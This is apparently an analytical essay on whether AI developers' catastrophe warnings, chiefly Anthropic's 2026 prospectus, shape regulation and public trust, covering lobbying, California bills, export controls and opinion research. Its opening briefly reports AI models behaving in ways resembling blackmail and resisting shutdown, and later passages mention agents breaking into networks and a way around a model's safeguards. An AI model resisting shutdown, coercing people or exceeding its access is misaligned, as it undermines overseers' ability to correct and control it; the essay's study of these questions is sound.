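Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning". She cites its reference to existential risk, the four models that broke into real systems, and Anthropic's admission that oversight is getting harder. She also cites the company's disclosure that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

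Mowshowitz, reading the same document two days later, concludes that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objects that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats giving AI the right aims as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

The passage about existential risk fits his description. Anthropic wrote of systems that "were misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with great autonomy, without saying who might allow this. It was more direct elsewhere, writing in the version Reuters saw that its own development of highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm".

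Mills and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they use different standards. Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinarily frank compared with other companies' prospectuses, but mild compared with what its own safety researchers have said in public. Mowshowitz's reading also counts against the view that talk of danger is a sales pitch. Investors are the most plausible audience for that pitch, and the prospectus is written for them, so Anthropic should have made the danger sound most dramatic there. If it toned the danger down, its managers probably thought that fear would put investors off. This is only modest evidence, however, because securities lawyers make almost everything sound duller.

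### Pessimism as part of the promise

In *Promising Pessimism* (2011), the sociologist Richard Tutton studied the risk statements of biotechnology companies and argued that they are part of how these companies make promises. When a company warns that regulators may reject its drug, it also tells investors that it has a drug, a plan for getting it approved and an understanding of the obstacles. The warning makes the promise more credible and helps protect the company if the promise fails.

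In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may be unable to train competitive models if it lacks enough computing power or uses it badly. An investor can also read this as a description of how the company expects to win. The founders write in their letter that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which presents the danger as a consequence of the product's power. Amodei made the same connection in his January essay, writing that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the risk.

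Tutton's account fits less well when Anthropic warns about the consequences of success. A biotechnology company mostly warns that its drug may not work, in which case investors lose money and patients are no worse off. Anthropic warns that its models may become too capable for anyone to control, and that insurers may be unable to cover the damage. An investor can't treat this as one more obstacle between the company and its profits. A close reading, like Barkett's of the chief executives' essays, also cannot show whether a warning reassured anyone.

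The filing's disclosures about governance could make it easier for Anthropic to act on its warnings. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the directors. Because the filing tells investors this before they buy shares, Anthropic would be better able to defend a costly pause if they sued. But Anthropic has only kept the freedom to pause, without committing to do so, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

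### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Risk factors filled about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus, or 14 percent, according to The Straits Times. In the version of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters compared with it, they filled about 80 of 261 pages, or 31 percent. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes", which implies that SpaceX had not done so four months earlier.

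Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has publicly put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20 percent, close to Amodei's estimate. If Mills is right, two companies with similarly worried chief executives faced the same disclosure rules, and only one warned investors about extinction. That would make Anthropic's warning partly a choice, not just a legal requirement. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is a smaller part of what its shareholders bought. Anthropic's leaders had built the company's reputation on safety, which made silence more awkward for them.

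OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic had all filed confidential drafts by June, and that OpenAI's offering is now expected next year. Its prospectus will be harder to interpret than Anthropic's, because its lawyers can copy wording that investors have already accepted.

Anthropic's earlier drafts may be more revealing. The SEC requires companies to release their confidential drafts at least 15 days before they start marketing shares, so anyone can compare the June draft with the October filing. If the June draft already contained the warning about existential risk, Anthropic did not add it in response to Coxon's resignation.

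## Do the statements shape regulation?

A company can call for strict rules in an essay and then suggest weaker ones to a senator's staff without risking the kind of lawsuit that investors can bring over a misleading prospectus. To judge whether developers' warnings shape regulation, and in whose favour, we have to compare their public demands with the detailed terms they lobby for, and both with what governments do.

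### What would count as capture

People who accuse developers of seeking regulatory capture usually mean that established firms support strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers can't meet them, a strategy the economist George Stigler described in 1971. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, companies can also capture policy by weakening or preventing a rule, but successfully lobbying for a law that serves the public interest isn't capture.

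A rule would be good evidence of Stigler's kind of capture if developers asked for it, it passed, and it burdened their rivals more than it burdened them. Even then, lawmakers might have passed it without being asked. Evidence of the weakening kind of capture would be a strict proposal that is softened or fails after developers object.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, the experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and remedies policymakers consider. They cited direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and companies' control over information about their own systems in nine. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and the majority worried about weak rules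 or none.

Only three interviewees discussed whether developers use rules against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that the billion-dollar cost of a training run already keeps newcomers out. The other said developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products, which is no longer true. The United States had hardly any AI law at the time, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies exert influence than of what that influence achieves.

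### The warnings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should have an agency to license the most capable AI models, with safety standards and independent audits. Two weeks later he, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Altman's licensing request fits Stigler's account better than any later request, because a licence is the classic barrier to newcomers. However, Altman also said the rules should not hold back small companies.

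Congress passed no such law. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House about testing their models. In October, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A small federal office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, survived, and ABC News reports that it still evaluates some of the companies' models.

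OpenAI privately asked for lighter regulation than Altman had called for in his testimony. In June 2023 *Time* reported that the company had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. Wei and colleagues cite that report in observing that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In May 2025, under a president who opposed regulation, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before releasing a model. He may have changed his mind, but his position also shifted in the same direction as the administration's.

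Biden's order came five months after the testimony, but that doesn't show Altman caused it. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and thousands of people with no stake in OpenAI had signed the open letter calling for a pause. Officials would probably have acted anyway, perhaps a little later.

### Two California bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill aimed at the catastrophes that developers had been warning about. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm.

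OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the matter instead, though it had little reason to think Congress would. If OpenAI had wanted strict rules as a barrier against smaller rivals, it could have supported the bill. Its opposition is strong evidence against the kind of capture Stigler described, in which an industry seeks regulation for its own benefit. But it also makes OpenAI's 2023 testimony in favor of regulation look like talk that committed the company to nothing.

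In a letter that July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, asking him to drop a planned state agency and bar the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this and publicly credited Anthropic among others. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he stopped short of endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls "mixed feelings", because a law written before the risks were clear might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers.

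Of the developers' attempts to influence regulation, this letter has the best-documented effect on a bill. Anthropic requested specific amendments, and the bill's author made specific changes and explained why. But he was responding to a list of amendments rather than a warning of catastrophe, and the amendments weakened the bill. Whether they also made it worse depends on whether Amodei was right about pointless requirements.

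Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it in the week before the legislature's final vote, writing that the requirements "would formalize practices" it already followed and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar ones.

One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described a selfish motive for such support. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. A sincere company would want the same law, because otherwise competitors could abandon their safety practices when those became expensive.

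Anthropic supported SB 53 and the bill passed, but it gives Anthropic little advantage over rivals. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups are exempt from them. The extra work falls mainly on large companies that had published less about safety, such as xAI. Anthropic's support also doesn't seem to have been decisive. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a panel of experts for advice. The panel recommended transparency in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match.

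Leading AI developers often disagree about safety laws, though they would be expected to agree if those laws protected them as a group. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic split from other technology companies over a proposal that developers hire independent evaluators every four months. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A rival group, Leading the Future, whose early funders included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to spend $125 million supporting candidates who want lighter regulation.

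### Mythos, Fable and the export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and restricted access to it because of its hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a shift in the debate to that announcement. Trump's officials had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security and trying to override state safety laws. By early June the president had signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity.

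On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against misuse. On 10 June it urged Congress to go further than the order by requiring independent safety tests, and Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

On 12 June the government blocked Mythos and Fable. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. To comply, Anthropic had to switch the models off for every customer, including Americans.

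The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially stop them from releasing new models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls at the end of June, citing a new evaluation of what he called "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The models returned on 1 July.

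Anthropic had asked for the government to have this power, but the government used it against Anthropic and without the law that was supposed to govern it. Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and that this action did not meet that standard. The order took Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days and left its rivals' models on sale, the opposite of what we would expect from the kind of capture Stigler described.

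A developer's risk claims more plausibly led to government action in this episode than in the other three. A way around a chatbot's safeguards is not normally a national emergency, and officials would have found it harder to treat this one as an emergency if Anthropic hadn't spent two months describing the underlying technology as a new kind of threat.

But other causes are possible. The hacking abilities were real, and the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's description. Some may also have held a grudge against the company. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic's lobbying against a ban on state AI laws had put it at odds with the administration. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that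 the government had not published the order, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much each reason mattered.

### From the essay to the draft bill

In his June essay, Amodei compared AI models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before anyone can fly in them. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the draft represented the proposals Anthropic had advocated since June. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) sets out the bill's terms, which differ from the June position in several ways.

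| Issue | Anthropic's public position in June | The draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence; developers may pay them |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or AI that automates AI research | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from hacking, biological weapons or loss of control |
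| Who can block it | The government, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it; no other agency or official may suspend a model |
| State laws | Congress should leave them alone unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law | The bill overrides some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported the company statement that gave Anthropic's June position on state laws. The draft would have overridden state rules on subjects covered by laws that Anthropic had helped to pass.

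Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker and thinks it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. Stanciuc reports Bullock's objection that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the easiest test at the lowest price.

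Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas written as legislation, and that the draft left out some things the company would eventually like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that when a company circulates a bill, everyone takes it as what the company is asking for, so a weak draft pulls the negotiation toward a weaker law. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

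The events of June may explain some of this. Anthropic had just lost its best products because of an unexplained letter, so it would naturally want a judge to approve any similar order, and Amodei had asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions even before the letter arrived. But the letter doesn't explain why the draft requires no licence for evaluators, or why it no longer includes the automation of AI research among the grounds for blocking a model, when Anthropic was about to tell investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. On those points, the draft fits Hashim's reading, that business interests won, better than it fits the essay.

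The draft has not become law, so it can't be a completed case of capture. Anthropic may have had more effect on a different bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), published two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, reported that his warning had jolted some lawmakers and that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill. In October the news service Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that the three had been close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Being able to hold up a Senate bill is real influence, but whether this was an attempt at capture depends on whether Anthropic thought the bill too strict or too weak, which is unclear from the report.

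### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centres quickly despite local opposition. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

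On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

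Amodei had asked for mandatory tests and government power to block models, and he got neither. OpenAI came closer to getting what it wanted. Its representatives had told reporters in September that developers would need independent auditors if the government declined to regulate, and the accord provides for auditors without regulation. The accord applies only to companies that sign, so it puts no burden on smaller rivals and isn't the kind of barrier Stigler described. It could still serve the industry by making a binding law seem less urgent.

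The timing suggests that the warnings helped bring about the accord, but Trump had other reasons to want one. AI agents had been breaking into outside networks for months, and he faced midterm elections in November. It is therefore hard to establish whether the warnings contributed.

### A government that rejects the warnings

Trump signed the accord in the same month that he called the danger a hoax. ABC News reported that Sacks blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. The White House also opposed state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, to regulate the most advanced AI died in the state senate after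 a letter from the administration. Anthropic had already faced disproportionate regulatory action when it warned investors of that risk in its prospectus.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because interest groups might sway it, but concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to seek regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades.

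When the AI industry tries to influence governments, it mostly argues against regulation rather than warning about AI's risks. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues examined 100 news stories published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances that fitted patterns of regulatory capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. A company that wants weak rules has little reason to frighten regulators. However, these instances are evidence more of attempts at influence than of results, and the stories come from 2023 to 2025, before developers' strongest warnings about AI.

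Companies can also get policymakers' attention without telling a frightening story. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Several of the companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws.

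This evidence weighs heavily against the idea that warnings have bought developers a friendly government, though it reveals less about what the developers intended.

### Setting the terms of the debate

Critics can reply that developers don't need to win the fight over a statute if they have already decided what counts as a reasonable one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the basic reason to expect this: policymakers who know they don't understand a technology ask the people who do, most of whom work for the companies.

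Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any government required such a document, and OpenAI published a similar framework that December. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with international approaches and finds that the same measures recur, including a safety framework, public disclosure and risk assessment. Laws now require roughly what the developers had already devised. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had predicted in 2024 that companies' voluntary policies would set the agenda for regulation.

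Warnings about AI may make it easier for developers to shape regulation in their own interests. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses a parable about laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more whiskey when the shops are closed. In R Street's account, sincere campaigners persuade lawmakers that a harm needs controlling, and industry lobbyists then bend the resulting rules toward their own interests. At an AI developer, the campaigner and the lobbyist may be colleagues or the same person.

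This reply is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. If Congress passes nothing, its proponents can say the companies stalled legislation; if Congress passes a mild law, that the companies wrote it; and if it passes a harsh one, that the companies wanted to crush their rivals. The reply becomes testable if its proponents predict that costly remedies will drop out of discussion after developers object to them.

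The power to shut a model down is the best example so far. SB 1047 would have required developers to build it in, and most large developers opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it for a reason of his own, saying that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*, neither of two AI bills that Newsom signed in 2026 contains a shutdown requirement, but Representative Ted Lieu called for one again in the week Coxon resigned.

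The accord's minimum standards will be a clearer test. If the standards require only what the six companies already do, the companies will have set the terms again. A requirement the companies have resisted, such as using licensed evaluators they can't choose themselves, would be evidence that someone else now sets the terms.

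## Do the warnings change public trust?

Developers have reason to care what voters think of them, because voters elect the politicians who might regulate AI. If warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch to the public, hearing them should make people think better of AI, or at least want it more.

Writers on this subject often conflate four effects that a warning can have separately. Someone who reads that AI could wipe out humanity might decide that AI is more powerful than she thought, and she might worry about it more. She might trust the company that warned her more, because it was frank, or less, because it is building the AI anyway. She might also pay less attention to harms that AI already causes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of American attitudes, makes part of this distinction by treating perceived risk separately from trust in governments, companies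 and AI systems.

### Extinction headlines

The best evidence on attention to present harms comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw no headlines. The others each saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI as an existential threat, its present harms, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in content.

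Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the average difference between people who saw the extinction headlines and people who saw none.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
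| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An effect of 0.25 would result if one reader in four moved up a point on the five-point scale. The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe in both studies that used the question. Only one number in the other rows is negative, though all of them should be if the headlines also distracted people from present harms. That number, −0.42, just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

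The experiments therefore count against the simplest form of the distraction argument. But participants could rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are limited. The people who saw no headlines had also lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the comparison shows only the effect of five more headlines, which may be much smaller than the effect of the earlier coverage.

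Study 2 also measured how powerful people thought AI was and how they felt about it. Those answers are directly relevant to Vinsel's idea of criti-hype, but the article's main results don't include them.

### Longer warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it, and found that it hardly does. To check that their method could detect a change of opinion, they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

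These readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society afterwards. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, was about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a change. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37 to 1, but the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which may account for some of that shift. It was unclear whether they became more afraid of humans losing control of AI.

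This experiment's closest measure of trust in companies was a task in which people divided the blame for a harm between the user, the developer and the AI itself. Readers blamed developers about as much as before. But some of the scenarios were mild, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. Such scenarios are a poor test of how people feel about a company that says its work may end the world.

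For the general public, then, warnings seem to be bad advertising. They may also be ineffective at rousing people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised them most and those about existential risk least. A cynical company might therefore prefer to warn about extinction rather than jobs, because a public that finds extinction too remote to act on will not demand much, although saying nothing would be safer still for the company.

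### The source of the warning

The researchers did not vary who gave the warning in any of these experiments. The source could matter when it is a developer, because readers might believe a company that speaks against its own product, or they might assume that it has an ulterior motive.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source of claims about AI's environmental effect in a study of 2,142 Americans. Participants read that AI was good or bad for the environment, according to either a scientist or a news outlet, then rated its effect from −100 to 100. A group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The bad news lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the press. The source therefore made almost no difference to the rating, and it mattered for only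 one of the many other outcomes, a preference about refrigerators.

Brodeur and colleagues' results on buying also bear on the sales-pitch view. Good news made people keener on appliances with built-in AI, while bad news left those preferences about the same. They conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". The claim about pessimism is too strong, because people who read the bad news also said they would use AI less in future. However, high electricity use doesn't suggest that a product is powerful in a way anyone would pay for, so the experiment can't show whether warning of a danger that does suggest such power would increase sales.

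Scientists and journalists also have no AI to sell, but an experiment in China in April 2026 included warnings from AI companies. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock Weibo post about a risk from AI, attributed to an AI company, scientists, the government, the traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants reported how credible they found the post, how much they feared AI, and how far they trusted AI and science. Zhang has released the raw data, but its description gives no results. With about 106 people for each source, the study could miss all but fairly large differences, and trust in AI companies was not among the main measures.

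Nobody seems to have published results that isolate the effect of having a developer as the source, or of reminding readers that the developer has something to sell. Researchers could test both without much difficulty. They could attribute the same warning to Anthropic, a university or a government, tell half the readers of each version about the source's finances, and ask all readers about each of the four kinds of opinion separately.

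Warnings about ordinary mistakes lower trust in the product. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people who saw structured warnings about using chatbots for health information rated their trust in chatbots at 2.73 on average, compared with 3.13 among 116 people who saw none. But the warnings did not change how confident people felt about judging when to rely on a chatbot.

### How newspapers passed the claims on

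Most people don't read a chief executive's 20,000-word essay but hear about it from the press, which selects from it and adds to it. Bareis shows how this worked for chatbots in a study of the excitement over ChatGPT that covers 17 prominent figures and 86 *New York Times* articles.

OpenAI's page for ChatGPT invited visitors to "Ask me anything!", which suggested that the chatbot knew things, although at first it could not look anything up. Elon Musk called it "scary good". The *Times* published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade a reporter that he was unhappily married, and Bill Gates announced that the age of AI had begun. By the spring of 2023 the discussion had turned to extinction. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted to the European Parliament the Center for AI Safety's statement, which developers had signed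 in May.

Journalists added some of the drama. The *Times* described competition between the companies as a battle and an arms race, and Bareis finds that the newspaper pushed this image harder than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Readers who thought of AI as a weapon in a war between companies may have got the idea from a headline rather than from the companies.

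Bareis chose the articles by hand from several hundred search results and interpreted them himself, without measuring what readers thought. His list of prominent figures groups Hinton and Bengio with Altman and Musk, so he can't separate warnings by developers from warnings by academics. He says the talk of apocalypse pushed aside questions about misinformation and who owns the models. This applies the distraction argument to the press, and someone could test it by counting stories on each subject before and after the open letters of 2023.

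He recommends not giving a platform to people who spread hype, since even criticism brings them attention. This would work equally well against a true warning, so it is dangerous advice for anyone who doesn't already know that the warnings are false.

### Opinion in late 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults taken on 24–28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said "about right". Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

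*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all of which found more negative answers than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent of people were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were in between. Surveys that leave out the middle option get more positive answers. Roser also reports a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably choose "somewhat concerned", so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to cause human extinction.

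Opinion elsewhere is more favorable. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Fear for the future tended to be higher in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). So people who worry about AI still use it, and a company that frightens the public may lose goodwill without losing many customers.

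The September polls came only a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings affected the results. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) had already claimed such an effect in its headline in March, but the communications professionals it quoted were discussing why chief executives talk this way and had no measurements of how it affected people.

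Polls taken once can't show whether the warnings changed public trust, because too much else was happening. AI agents had been breaking into networks all year, and many people feared for their jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentions that data centres had become an issue in major races before the midterm elections. Older films were also an influence. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that a notable share of people, answering in their own words, brought up *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

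The timing doesn't fit a simple link between warnings and trust either. Opinion had soured before September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reported that views of AI had worsened even as its use rose. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. Those two years came after the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction. Views also differed by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, whose president had called the danger a hoax.

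A better study would interview the same people before and after a prominent warning and ask which of them had heard it. People who follow AI news would still differ from the rest. Most of the questions above are about AI or its pace, so the answers provide little evidence of whether Americans trust Anthropic more or less for having warned them.

### Crying wolf

People might eventually ignore repeated warnings if no disaster follows. Critics of AI developers often bring up GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back for several months in 2019 for fear of misuse. Researchers who study weather warnings have looked for this "cry wolf" effect for decades, with mixed results.

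The strongest evidence that false alarms make people heed warnings less comes from tornadoes. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings have been false alarms, but the rate varies from place to place. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where recent false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

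Hurricane evacuations provide contrary evidence. In 1996 officials told South Carolina's coastal residents to leave before two hurricanes, both of which came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned residents afterwards and found that the first false alarm had little effect on whether people left the second time. People may forgive a forecaster more readily when they can watch the storm on television and see how narrowly it missed them.

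Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people took fewer precautions after a near miss if it looked like proof of safety, and more if it looked like a disaster that almost happened. Hassabis encouraged people to see the hacking incidents of 2026 as disasters that almost happened when he called them "early warning shots".

Conflicting warnings may be less of a problem than they seem. In two online experiments with 599 residents of China, *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* found that when a government and an AI system gave conflicting warnings about a disaster, people tended to follow the more serious one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. Hinton and LeCun disagree at least as sharply about AI. But slowing down an industry is more disruptive than moving to higher ground for a night, so people may be less inclined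 to follow the more serious warning about AI.

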